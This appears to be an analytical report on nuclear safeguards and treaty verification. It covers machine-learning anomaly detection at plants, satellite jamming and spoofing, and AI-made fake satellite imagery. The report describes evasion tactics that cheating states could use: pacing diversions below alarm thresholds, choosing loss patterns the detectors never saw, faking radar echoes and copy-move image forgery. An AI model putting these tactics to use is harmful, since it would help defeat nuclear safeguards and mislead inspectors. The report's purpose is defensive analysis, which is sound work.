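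Inspectors could in principle get these readings cheaply, because operators already collect them to run the plant safely. But Grimes, Otto and Wilson of PNNL write in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* (2022) that joint use of operators' data remains limited, partly because it is hard to assure inspectors that nobody has tampered with the instruments.

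### Forging a consistent set of readings

Replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, would be a crude way to get false data past a digital twin. The amount and composition of the fuel entering a plant vary, so last month's tank levels would not match this month's deliveries. A better forgery has to stay close to the plant's real readings and differ from them only where material goes missing.

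*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a model trained on an industrial network's own data could generate fake sensor readings. The paper considers hackers who want to damage a plant. An inspected state would be better placed to fake readings because it owns the plant, has years of genuine data and might also have a copy of the plant's digital twin.

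In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, Plachinda and Reyes (2022) of Idaho National Laboratory consider a state that intercepts plant data on their way to the IAEA. By altering the data, the state could make the predictions of the plant's digital twin differ from what the plant is doing, and so hide a diversion. They propose a combined model of the physical plant and its network on which others could test such attacks. Their work establishes that the attack is plausible, but not how often it would succeed.

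Grimes and his colleagues studied the most important question for the defence: how many instruments inspectors need to trust. They used example data from a nuclear facility to develop an algorithm to detect signs of particular operations. They then used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be for the operator to hide those signs if some instruments were authenticated and the operator could falsify readings only from the rest.

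The two tanks show why a few authenticated instruments can be enough. If the gauge on tank B is authenticated, the operator can't hide the missing centimetre there. The operator can change the flow meter to read 490 litres, but the gauge on tank A still records that 500 litres left. If that gauge is authenticated too, the operator can't hide the discrepancy. If it isn't, the operator can falsify it and move the discrepancy to the tank before, and so on until the false account reaches an authenticated instrument or the plant's own delivery records. Inspectors should therefore put authenticated instruments on both sides of the places where someone could remove material, since even twenty authenticated thermometers elsewhere in the plant would not help.

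Operators may also refuse to share data that contain commercial or security secrets. *Novel Approaches to Enhancing Anomaly Detection and Surety in Safeguards Data* (2025) combines anomaly detection with two methods that address this. One is a distributed ledger, in which several parties hold copies of the record so that none of them can secretly rewrite it. The other is multi-party computation, in which computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. For example, an operator could split 7 into 12 and −5, and 9 into 3 and 6, then send 12 and 3 to one computer and −5 and 6 to another. The computers' sums, 15 and 1, add up to the correct total of 16, though neither computer receives the 7 or the 9.

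Preliminary results on data from the MINOS testbed, which imitate safeguards data, were encouraging. With these methods, operators could safely contribute safety and security logs they would otherwise withhold, so a forger would have to falsify more records. But a ledger also preserves false entries, and multi-party computation makes it harder for inspectors to notice odd ones.

### Learning what is normal at a reprocessing plant

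Sandia and PNNL tested how well a model could detect a loss when nobody was forging the data. Shoman and colleagues simulated a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and produced about 100 different operating years of 270 days each. Their system had three steps:

1. Neural networks learned to predict readings for several isotopes, such as caesium-137 and plutonium-241, in three parts of the plant.
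2. A second algorithm, called an isolation forest, examined the differences between the predictions and the readings. It splits the data again and again at random points, and treats a reading as abnormal if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.
3. An alarm went off if enough of the recent readings were abnormal, for example 10 of the last 15.

None of this required examples of theft. Under ideal conditions, the system detected losses better than the traditional trend test at about the same false alarm rate. These conditions included plenty of training data, a well-chosen alarm rule, no disturbances in the plant, and sensors calibrated against each other so that they all had the same systematic error. Without that calibration, the system did worse than the trend test, and very poorly on most of the losses.

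Separately calibrated sensors make losses harder to detect because their errors can differ. If one sensor reads 1% too high and another 2% too low, a model that compares them finds a gap of about 3% even when nothing is missing. Training data collected under many different calibrations contain many such gaps, so the model learns to treat them as normal and misses a real loss of the same size. If both sensors read 1% too high, the comparison is still sound. Shoman and colleagues describe separate calibration as close to current practice, so the worse result, with separately calibrated sensors, is more realistic.

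The experiment also revealed weaknesses that a cheating operator could exploit, though Shoman and colleagues didn't test an attacker. The networks' predictions stayed poor after a simulated disturbance ended. An operator could cause a harmless-looking disturbance, such as a small leak, and divert material while inspectors were still retraining the model.

An operator who knew the alarm rule could also divert material without triggering it. If the alarm required 30 abnormal readings in 50 hours, for example, the operator could slow or pause the diversion whenever the count approached 30. Inspectors could keep the rule secret and use several rules with different time windows, although every extra rule adds some false alarms.

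### Losses the model has not seen

Examples of theft improve a model only if they resemble what the state does. Shoman and Honnold tested this on a simulated enrichment plant, using the kinds of readings inspectors could realistically obtain. They trained a standard time-series classifier on one pattern of loss and tested it on others. They measured its performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means the model missed almost all the losses or almost all its alarms were false.

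| Losses in the training data | Normal operation | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern 1 only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 2 only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 only | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Small equal losses everywhere | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Large equal losses everywhere | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Small random losses everywhere | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
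| Large random losses everywhere | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

A model trained on the first pattern recognised it almost perfectly but was nearly useless for detecting the other two. A state that knew which patterns of theft the developers had simulated could choose a different one.

For the lower four rows, Shoman and Honnold tried to fix this by training the model on artificial losses spread over the whole plant, a pattern nobody would expect from a real thief. The model then detected much more of the diversion it hadn't been trained on, but no training set worked well against everything. With large artificial losses, the model detected almost none of pattern 3, the hardest to detect. Small ones improved detection of pattern 3 but led to more false alarms, because the model became worse at recognising normal operation.

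Where the loss occurs may matter more than its exact shape. In an earlier experiment on a similar simulated plant, Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities*, found that a model trained on one loss scored 0.84 on a new loss that affected a location covered in its training. A model trained on a loss elsewhere scored 0.01 on the same test. Developers should therefore simulate losses at every point where someone could remove material from the plant, since there are far fewer such points than possible ways of stealing.

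Simulated training data need not be perfect either. When Shoman and Honnold gave some of the plant's normal readings the wrong average, performance hardly changed, because the model relied very little on those readings. Developers can therefore concentrate on modelling the important readings accurately. But a forger with access to the model could work out which few readings to falsify.

### An agent trained to divert fuel

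Developers can also let a program search for the thefts that a detector misses. Dunbrack (2024) tried this for a reactor in a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-Based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards*. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. The number and energies of these particles depend on the reactor's power and on which isotopes are splitting, so a detector outside the reactor could help check the fuel inside without using the operator's instruments.

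In the simulation, one software agent played the cheating state. It chose how many fuel assemblies to remove, which ring of the core to take them from, how enriched the replacement uranium should be, and what power to run the reactor at. A second agent adjusted the training of the classifier that had to detect the diversion. The first agent started with 100 roughly random attempts, then used the results to look for diversions that the classifier handled badly. In theory, repeating this should produce a classifier that can detect any diversion.

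The classifiers became only partly robust and did worse than conventional statistical methods that needed no such training. The diverting agent soon settled on almost the same ring and the same enrichment every time, and switched between two values for the number of assemblies and the power. This may have limited what the classifier could learn, though Dunbrack's second agent also had little effect on how well the first one did.

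The agent could help hide a diversion by raising the reactor's power, without falsifying any antineutrino readings. Replacing plutonium fuel with uranium changes the antineutrino signal, and running the reactor slightly harder can offset some of the change. At about 102% of full power, the classifier could not exceed its detection target. The state would also have to misreport the power, so an independent measurement could expose the deception, but only if it was accurate to well under 2%.

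### Newer detectors

Some newer results on unseen diversions are more promising. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* presents a deep-learning method for plants that recycle used fuel. It compresses the sensor data into short summaries, which filters out noise and speeds up the analysis. A model that handles both images and text then uses the plant's flow diagram to rank the suspicious readings from upstream to downstream, and the method takes the first as the likely source of the loss. Its developers report that it accurately identified losses it had not been trained on and located where they began. This is an advance if it holds at other plants. However, filtering out noise does not necessarily protect against forged data, and falsifying one upstream reading might send inspectors to the wrong tank.

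*Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* describes the use of an isolation forest on the digital twin of a small research reactor. One team caused anomalies in a simulated exercise, and the algorithm found six significant ones it hadn't seen before, with a reported accuracy of 99%. With only six detections, the true detection rate could be as low as about 61%, even if the algorithm missed none. Accuracy can also mislead when nearly all the data are normal, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate if 1% of the readings were abnormal.

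Inspectors can install their own sensors instead of relying on the operator's data. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) used vibrations and sound to follow a machine that chops up fuel elements. Inspectors could compare the activity these sensors detect with what the operator declares. But on sensors the models hadn't been trained on, even the best models had a precision of 53% to 69%, so roughly a third to a half of their detections were wrong. For now, inspectors would have to collect training data for each new sensor.

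### Random remeasurement

The most dependable check on false figures needs no AI. The operator declares what each item contains, and inspectors then choose some items at random and measure them with their own instruments. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the declarations for eight are false. If inspectors remeasure 25, the chance that they miss all eight is

(75/100) × (74/99) × … × (68/93) ≈ 0.09

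so they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. According to Dunbrack, the IAEA plans sample sizes for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the risk. With eight false declarations, remeasuring three containers gives about 22%, eight gives about 50%, and 25 is the smallest number that reaches 90%.

The operator must commit to its figures before it learns which containers the inspectors will choose, and must have no chance to refill a container afterwards. The inspectors must also choose at random, because an operator that can predict the selection will make sure those containers match its figures. If these conditions hold, knowing the method gives the operator no advantage, whereas knowing a machine-learning model does.

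The operator can still decide how to spread the theft. If each of 100 containers should hold 2 kg, it can steal 8 kg by emptying four, and inspectors who remeasure 25 containers will find an empty one only about 69% of the time. It can instead halve the contents of eight, which brings the chance of detection back to 91% if the instruments reliably recognise a half-full container. Or it can take 80 grams from all 100. Every container is then short, but a single measurement with a random error of 100 grams would usually not reveal the shortage. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the random error to 20 grams, which makes the shortage obvious unless the instrument also has a systematic error. Inspectors therefore combine quick measurements of many items with precise ones of a few.

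Random selection is harder to apply to a liquid that flows continuously, but inspectors can take samples at random times and compare them with readings the operator has already submitted. If the operator falsified the readings on 8 of 100 days and inspectors have independent samples from 25 randomly chosen days, the odds are the same as for the containers.

Machine learning can reduce this work by suggesting where to look, but inspectors should not let it choose every container. Suppose a model picks 15 of the 25 containers and the inspectors pick the other ten at random. If the operator's false data lead the model to pick only correctly declared containers, the chance of finding a falsely declared one falls from 91% to about 65%. If the model had picked all 25, the chance would be zero.

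## Jamming of satellites, positioning signals and data links

Random remeasurement relies on the operator being unable to stop inspectors from reading their own instruments. The inspected state can sometimes block those readings when the instrument is a satellite or a camera on a radio link. It can transmit noise at the satellite while launchers leave their base, or cut the camera's link for a night, leaving the inspectors with nothing to compare with the state's declaration.

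### Jamming, spoofing and outages

Jamming overwhelms a signal with noise so that the receiver can't recover it, while spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as real. Inspectors know when jamming has left a gap in their record, but they don't notice successful spoofing because the record looks complete.

An outage is an unintended loss of signal, caused for example by a storm or a broken antenna. It can look just like jamming when the only evidence is missing data, so a state that jams will naturally claim an outage. Measuring the total power at the receiver can often distinguish the two, because jamming raises it, while a dead transmitter leaves only the usual background noise. Inspectors therefore need equipment that logs signal strength even when it can't decode anything.

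### Why radar is exposed

A radar satellite sends a pulse to the ground and builds its image from the echo. The pulse spreads out on the way down and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Each trip weakens the signal with the square of the distance, so the echo weakens with the fourth power. A jammer's signal makes only one trip:

echo = P · G · σ · A / ((4π)² · R⁴)

jammer = E · A / (4π · R²)

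Here P is the satellite's transmitting power, G is how strongly its antenna concentrates that power, σ is the target's radar cross-section (how large it appears to radar), A is the area of the receiving antenna, R is the distance, and E is the jammer's effective power in the satellite's direction. Doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker but the jammer's signal only 4 times weaker.

In a hypothetical case, a satellite is 700 km from a truck, with P = 4,000 watts, G = 50,000 and σ = 100 square metres. Dividing the second formula by the first shows that the signal from a jammer with an effective power of one watt would be about 300 times as strong at the satellite as the truck's echo.

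The processing that turns echoes into an image recovers much of this loss. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes of many pulses, sent from different points along the orbit, as if one very long antenna had received them. Echoes from the truck reinforce each other, whereas noise partly cancels. Adding 1,000 echoes improves the signal-to-noise ratio 1,000 times, and matching each echo to the shape of the transmitted pulse might improve it another 1,000 times. With a total gain of a million, the signal from the truck in the example is more than 3,000 times stronger than the one-watt jammer's noise. Distance also matters less than in the formula, because a more distant satellite keeps the truck in its beam for longer and collects more echoes.

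A weak jammer fails, but a military transmitter that concentrates its power on the satellite can overcome the gain. Software can also filter out interference that occupies only a few frequencies, but this helps little against noise across the satellite's whole band.

### Lasers, positioning signals and data links

A laser on the ground can dazzle an optical satellite by shining into its telescope and flooding part of the image with light. A stronger beam can permanently damage the sensor. The laser has to track the satellite across the sky and needs clear weather, but clouds would also block the satellite's view of the site.

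The U.S. Space Force claims in its *Space Threat Fact Sheet* that China, a U.S. rival, has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors. *CSIS Space Threat Assessment 2025* (Swope, Bingen and colleagues, 2025) found no public indication that any country had tested or used such a laser in the previous year. However, a government that noticed a laser being used on a satellite might not have told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

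Satellite positioning is much easier to disturb because GPS signals, sent from about 20,000 km up, are so faint on the ground that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. Inspectors use positioning to confirm that they are at the right site, and a treaty could use it to track tagged launchers. The signals also carry the time, so if a surveillance camera sets its clock by GPS, an attacker sending false signals could make it stamp a picture with the wrong time and sign that time as genuine. A camera with its own clock can reject a sudden jump in GPS time, although an attacker might shift the time slowly enough to avoid detection.

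Data links are most exposed to jamming when they begin on the inspected state's territory. A reconnaissance satellite can store its pictures and send them down when it is over a friendly country, but a camera in a reactor hall has to transmit from inside the inspected state. The stations that monitor for nuclear tests also send their readings by communications satellite to a data centre. Jamming such a link delays the evidence without destroying it if the device keeps a signed copy. The delay may still be enough for a state that needs only a few days before anyone reacts.

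### False targets in radar images

Spoofing a radar satellite means receiving its pulse and sending back an imitation echo. The satellite works out distance from the echo's delay, so an extra delay of 0.67 microseconds makes a false object appear 100 metres farther away. To set the false object's position along the satellite's path as well, the spoofer has to change the echo's phase from pulse to pulse as a real object there would.

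Space agencies routinely calibrate radar satellites with transponders, boxes on the ground that amplify each radar pulse and return it. Each transponder appears in the image as a bright point, so an attacker could add a false point the same way. Faking a convincing launcher is far harder, because it needs many points with the right brightness and a shadow behind them. Engineers have studied such false scenes mostly in computer simulations, which provide little evidence of how well the scenes would work against a real satellite and a suspicious analyst.

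A state could use false echoes to make a launcher appear to be at its base after it has left. Under Morić and Korda's proposal, a radar reflector may mark an empty silo, so a false echo that imitates the reflector could also make a loaded silo look empty. Both uses are inferences from the physics.

The satellite operator can respond by changing the pulse unpredictably, so that a recording of an earlier pulse no longer matches. Two satellites looking from different directions at the same time offer a stronger check, because a false object computed for one will usually appear in the wrong place in the other's image, or not at all.

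### Recorded interference

The best-documented interference with radar images involves Sentinel-1, a pair of European civilian satellites whose data anyone can download. Their radar works at 5.405 gigahertz, in a band that military radars also use. Hackaday's *You Can Find Military Radars On Publicly Available Satellite Data* (2022) explains that a military radar leaves a bright streak across an area 250 km long and 5 km wide. Satellite passes in different directions produce streaks at different angles, and the radar is near where they cross.

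One of these crosses lies directly over Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona, the main facility of its weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond*, the likely cause is a Patriot air-defence battery guarding the site. Two others mark batteries near facilities that the same article links to Israeli nuclear weapons work. Dimona is the clearest case of interference at a nuclear site, and the interference appears to be a side effect of air defence. Some known Patriot sites produce no cross, so an image without one doesn't rule out a radar.

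Analysts have also mistaken unintended radar interference for attacks. In July 2021, Defence Blog updated a story about jamming after open-source analysts concluded that an ordinary radar had interfered with Sentinel-1. Withington's *Deliberate Interference?* traced similar streaks in satellite images during the war in Ukraine most probably to the 96L6, a Russian air-surveillance radar, and judged that nobody had aimed it at the satellites.

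The Space Review's *Russia gears up for electronic warfare in space (part 1)* describes Russian mobile ground systems built to interfere with radar reconnaissance satellites, among them the Krasukha-4. Russia also has a growing motive to use them. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that Russian analysts are alarmed by commercial synthetic aperture radar (SAR) because it defeats the camouflage and deception their forces rely on. Russian military writers now treat Western commercial satellite networks as legitimate targets.

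In late May 2026, four Russian military satellites moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a Finnish company's radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. *Checkmate?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, calls the intention unclear. A nearby satellite could jam ICEYE-X36 with much less power than a ground station would need. But entering the same orbital plane is not itself interference, and the move may have been meant as surveillance or a threat.

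Interference with positioning is far more common. CSIS's 2025 assessment describes widespread jamming and spoofing of GPS in and near Russia and throughout the Middle East. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* adds that jamming in Iran had increased greatly by the end of February 2026, and discusses the spoofing of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, in that country. It also finds that countries at war have so far used only non-destructive methods against satellites. Iran matters because inspectors still have to account for its enriched uranium, but jamming a wide area during a conflict has obvious military purposes.

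No public case shows a state jamming a sensor to conceal a breach of a nuclear treaty, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. In a 2020 study for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, Gleason and Riesbeck write that the United States doesn't publicly attribute interference with its satellites, partly because doing so might reveal what the satellites can do.

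### Twelve hours at a silo

How much a lost image matters depends on how long the violation stays visible. In *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, a Sandia study, Edenburn and Trost (2000) considered 154 Russian SS-18 missiles that an expected treaty would have stripped of their warheads. They assumed, as a rough estimate, that putting the warheads back on one missile takes 12 hours. Morić and Korda cite the figure as the time needed to load a whole missile into its silo, which is a different task, so 12 hours is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for either.

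A closed silo looks the same from above whether or not its missile carries warheads, so a satellite has to photograph work on the warheads while it is under way. Suppose the work takes 12 hours, satellites photograph the silo four times in that period, and each picture has an independent 70% chance of revealing the work. The chance that at least one picture reveals it is then 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. Jamming two of the pictures lowers that to 91%, and jamming three lowers it to 70%.

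Even a 70% chance of detection per picture is a serious risk for a state that reloads many missiles. If it reloads five, and one picture of each reload remains, the chance that at least one picture reveals a reload is 99.8%, so jamming is most useful for hiding small violations.

Jamming also helps a host by lengthening the time between usable pictures. If a satellite comes over every ten hours, a 12-hour job always overlaps with at least one pass. Edenburn and Trost therefore required every silo to come into view at least once every 12 hours. A host that jams one pass gets 20 hours without a usable picture, and because orbits are predictable, it can choose the pass in advance. Edenburn and Trost thought it impractical for a host to stop work, move its equipment and close the silo door whenever a satellite approached, but a host that jammed the pass would not have to.

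Their calculation for the whole missile force shows how much the timing of jamming matters. If Russia reloaded eight missiles a day, about four of the 154 silos would be open at any time, and a picture of a random silo would have a 2.6% chance of showing it open. Reloading 30 missiles would take just under four days. At 9,000 pictures a year, satellites would take about 92 in that time and have roughly a 90% chance of catching an open silo. If jamming spoiled half the pictures at random, the chance would fall to about 70%. If the host spoiled only those that would have shown an open silo, the chance would be zero, even though nearly all the pictures would be intact.

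### When software treats a gap as "nothing seen"

When an image is missing or full of noise, an AI system that counts launchers may skip the date, repeat the previous count, or record that it detected nothing. The last is an easy mistake, because a detector looks for shapes it learned from clean pictures and usually finds none in noise. The database then contains a zero, and someone who reads it later can't tell whether the base was empty or the satellite was jammed.

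Software that records a jammed picture as "nothing seen" underestimates the chance of cheating. Suppose inspectors start with a 10% suspicion that a host is loading a missile, or odds of 1 to 9. Ignoring false alarms, each unjammed picture that shows no work multiplies the odds by 0.3, so four of them reduce the suspicion to about 0.09%. If the host jams three of the four, only one picture counts, and the suspicion should be about 3.2%. The software still reports 0.09%, which is about 36 times too low.

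The correct figure may be higher still. If three gaps in a row are three times as likely with a cheating host as with an honest one, the estimated probability of cheating rises to about 9%. Standard methods for filling in missing data often assume that the gaps are unrelated to what is missing, but a cheating host causes gaps when it has something to hide.

Change detection with radar phase can fail in the opposite way. It treats lost coherence as a sign that something moved, and jamming noise destroys coherence across the whole streak. Analysts then can't pick out the track of a truck near a warhead bunker, because everything around it seems to have changed too. If this happens every week, they will be tempted to mask the area out.

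The software should be able to report "could not see" as well as "seen" and "not seen". It should measure the quality of each part of an image before classifying it, withhold a verdict where noise is too strong, and show analysts how long it has been since the last usable image of each site. Developers can test this by adding simulated jamming to images with known contents and checking that the count changes to "unknown" instead of falling.

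### The rule against interference

From 1972 until February 2026, at least one treaty in force between Washington and Moscow banned interference with national technical means. The rule began with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement, and later nuclear treaties repeated it in nearly the same words. Under New START, each side agreed to use its national technical means in line with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use concealment that impedes verification.

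The treaties never said which satellites the rule covered. Gleason and Riesbeck explain that both governments wanted to protect their methods, leave room for new technology and keep a potential cheat unsure what the other side could see. In practice, the two governments extended the rule to all of each other's military and intelligence satellites. The ambiguity was less helpful for commercial satellites, whose status remained unclear even as analysts came to depend on them.

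The rule also legitimised spying from orbit. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration against collecting intelligence by satellite. In 1972 it accepted satellite overflight for checking treaties, though some Soviet officials kept objecting to spy satellites into the late 1970s.

The last such promise in force between the two countries ended when New START expired. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains similar language but has never entered into force. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty still obliges states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before causing harmful interference. Many scholars think deliberate interference would breach it, but its text is vaguer than New START's and sets out no procedure for disputes.

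Gleason and Riesbeck expected the lapse of New START to make jamming more likely in a crisis, because military lawyers would no longer object that it broke the treaty. They suggested a separate agreement covering only non-interference. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, agreed that the norm had been eroding for some time and questioned China's commitment to it, according to Breaking Defense's *End Of New START Could Risk US Sats*. Jamming grew while the treaty was still in force, which supports her view. Restoring the rule would be worthwhile because it would give inspectors grounds for complaint, but a state already willing to break limits on warheads might break this rule too.

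### Does jamming reveal itself?

People often reply that jamming is a poor way to cheat because it is easy to detect. The Sentinel-1 streaks support this, and anyone can map them with Bellingcat's *Radar Interference Tracker*, a free tool from a group of investigative journalists. A host that switched on a jammer for the first time on the night it moved warheads would draw attention to the location.

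Interference is weak evidence of cheating when it is routine. A missile base may have an air-defence radar that causes interference most days for good reasons, and the host can run it more often than it needs to. Suppose inspectors think there is a 1% chance that the base is cheating on a given day, and that interference always accompanies cheating. If interference also occurs on 1% of innocent days, seeing it raises their estimate to about 50%. If it occurs on 60% of innocent days, the estimate rises to only 1.7%. The host could make interference routine months before it broke any rule.

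A host cannot blame all jamming on routine interference, however. The Patriot radar that disturbs Sentinel-1 does not explain noise on most commercial radar satellites, which use frequencies around 9.6 gigahertz, and no radar explains a dazzled optical camera. A host that needs to blind all of these sensors within the same few hours therefore needs several innocent explanations. Jamming shows that something interfered, and often where, but the host can deny its purpose as long as only one kind of sensor is affected.

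### Mixed sensors, more satellites and inspections after gaps

This makes a mixture of sensors the most useful technical defence. Inspectors can combine radar satellites on different frequencies with optical and infrared ones, and compare when each lost its view. Even an optical image too poor to show an open silo door may show the loading vehicles around it. Morić and Korda cite American guidelines under which the door requires a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres and the vehicles require only 2.5 to 4.5 metres.

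More satellites shorten the intervals between passes and force the host to jam more often. If they all use the same band, however, one jammer can work against each in turn, so they help less than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. Adding a satellite of a different kind usually helps more than adding another of the same kind.

Evidence that lasts is even better, because inspectors can check it later. Edenburn and Trost studied tamper-protected sensors on silo doors that would report any opening by satellite link. If the host jams the link, a sensor that keeps its own record can still show inspectors that the door opened. Edenburn and Trost estimated that monitoring all 154 silos this way would cost $3.6 million a year, against about $46 million for 9,000 satellite images. Both estimates are from 2000, and satellite images have since become much easier to get, but sensors still have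 the advantage that nobody has to observe the work while it is happening.

A treaty could also require the host to open a random selection of silos soon after inspectors lost sight of a missile field for more than 12 hours. Visiting inspectors or a passing satellite could then check them. If the host had reloaded eight of 154 missiles during the gap, opening ten silos would have about a 42% chance of exposing at least one, and opening 20 about a 68% chance, assuming the inspectors could reliably recognise a reloaded missile. If the host had reloaded only one, opening 20 silos would have a 13% chance of exposing it.

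Such a rule removes the need to prove who jammed the satellites or why. It also discourages routine interference, because a host that runs its radar every day would have to keep opening silos. But storms and satellite failures also cause gaps, and a third party could jam the satellites to force an honest state to expose its missiles. Negotiators would have to exclude gaps that the inspecting side caused, let the host announce radar exercises in advance, and cap the number of openings per year. The cap would need to be secret or generous, since a host that knew it had been reached could jam for the rest of the year without having to open more silos.

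## Synthetic images, video and documents

Synthetic media are images, video, sound or text made or altered with AI. They are usually called deepfakes when the purpose is to deceive. When jamming or a commercial restriction cuts off fresh satellite images, someone can fill the gap with false ones. During the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the American satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. In two weeks of the same war, the New York Times counted more than 110 fake AI-generated videos and images.

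### Hiding, fabricating and denying

A state that has secretly built an enrichment hall in breach of a treaty could have a satellite company under its influence replace the hall with farmland in the pictures the company sells. If the state has built no hall, a rival could circulate a fake picture of one. And if a genuine picture of a hall appears, the state can claim that AI made it. Researchers call this last advantage the liar's dividend, because convincing fakes make real evidence easier to deny.

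Hiding the hall is the hardest of these, because the deception has to work in every picture of the site for as long as the hall stands. Fake evidence of a hall only has to be believed until governments have acted. The liar's dividend requires no fake, since it consists of dismissing real evidence as fabricated.

### Which evidence is exposed

Social media posts, leaked documents, and resold or reposted satellite images are the evidence most exposed to fakery, because they reach inspectors through people the inspectors don't know. The IAEA's open-source analysts use some of this material, and Parada and colleagues list AI-made fakes, including manipulated satellite images, among the risks to that work.

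In May 2025, just after fighting between India and Pakistan, a forged memo appeared to confirm a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear facility. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* quotes a scientist who noticed that the memo named indium-192, which nobody sells as a sealed source, where a real author would have written iridium-192. Soch Fact Check found garbled words and a hospital that doesn't exist, and reported that the IAEA had denied any leak. The garbling resembles the output of an image generator, though a bad scan could also cause it. A current language model would probably avoid both the spelling mistakes and the wrong isotope.

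An image that a verifier orders directly is much safer. The verifier chooses the place and the time, and the file comes straight from the company that owns the satellite. A forger would have to control the company or break into the delivery. (False video inserted into a surveillance camera's stream is likewise a hacking problem, and signatures protect against it.)

The company that sells an image can still alter it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) writes in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that a Dutch company once sold it a doctored image of Volkel, a Dutch air base widely believed to store American nuclear bombs. Governments have more often had mapping services blur sensitive sites, which reveals where the sites are. FAS fears that AI will make it easy to replace a missile silo in an image with something ordinary. It doesn't expect this to fool another country's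 military intelligence, which can use its own satellites. The IAEA has no satellites, so its best protection is to buy images from several companies under different governments.

### How satellite images are faked

People faked satellite images before the current AI tools existed. Russia published faked satellite images of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 (DW's *Fact check*, 2026). The first academic work on AI fakes used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021) describes a two-step version, in which one GAN turns a satellite image into a base map and another generates a new satellite image from the map. The survey *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) already covered images made from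 scratch, edits to real ones, and conversion from one kind of sensor to another.

Most newer tools use diffusion. During training, developers add noise to real images and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text description or a map.

A forger rarely needs a whole new landscape, however. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, a collection of real and fake overhead images from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, include the main ways of changing part of a real one. In copy-move, the forger copies an object and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture. In splicing, the object comes from a different picture. In inpainting, the forger marks an area and a diffusion model fills it with new content. To hide the seam, Arndt and colleagues blend the edges:

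new pixel = α · inserted pixel + (1 − α) · original pixel

Here α is close to 1 inside the inserted object and falls gradually to 0 around it. If the object has a brightness of 200, the ground has a brightness of 100 and α is 0.25, the blended pixel has a brightness of 125. With copy-move, a forger could turn 24 launchers into 30 without generating any imagery, because each added launcher would be copied from a photograph of a real one.

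### Fakes from the wars of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case involves the Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper. Early in the 2026 war it posted two satellite images on X, claiming they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW counted more than 950,000 views. The site was an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the position of every vehicle. The "after" picture contained buildings missing from the first, and Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark from Google's own AI in it, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*. BBC Verify and the fact-checking organisation Misbar also debunked the claim.

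Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed the damage. Someone who learned only that the Tehran Times picture was fake could wrongly conclude that no attack had happened. A cheating state could try to cause the same mistake by planting poor fakes of its own violation.

Another forger used an X account to pose as MizarVision, a Shanghai firm that analyses satellite images, and posted a picture of smoke over a Qatari refinery. DW found the refinery's real tank layout on Google Earth and noticed that all the explosions in the picture were at nearly the same stage, as if someone had copied one of them. MizarVision said it had no connection with any account using its name on X.

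Some fakes have concerned nuclear sites. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, Facebook users in Ethiopia shared a video of warheads in an underground hall and another supposedly showing Iran moving its enrichment equipment before the attack. Fikru Gemta, in *AI-generated videos do not show Iran relocating nuclear facilities before US strikes*, traced both to earlier uploads that carried visible marks of AI video tools. The second had been online since 4 June, more than two weeks before the bombing. A widely shared picture of a human chain around the Bushehr power plant carried Google's watermark. Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* points out that the picture shows the chimney on the wrong side of the reactor dome.

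On 30 July 2026 Google made such pictures even easier to produce by launching a Google Earth tool that generated a satellite image of any place from a typed request. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for several images, including one of a nuclear plant in Iran, and that the tool refused none of his requests. FAS used it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google withdrew the tool a day after launching it and said it would work on stronger guardrails.

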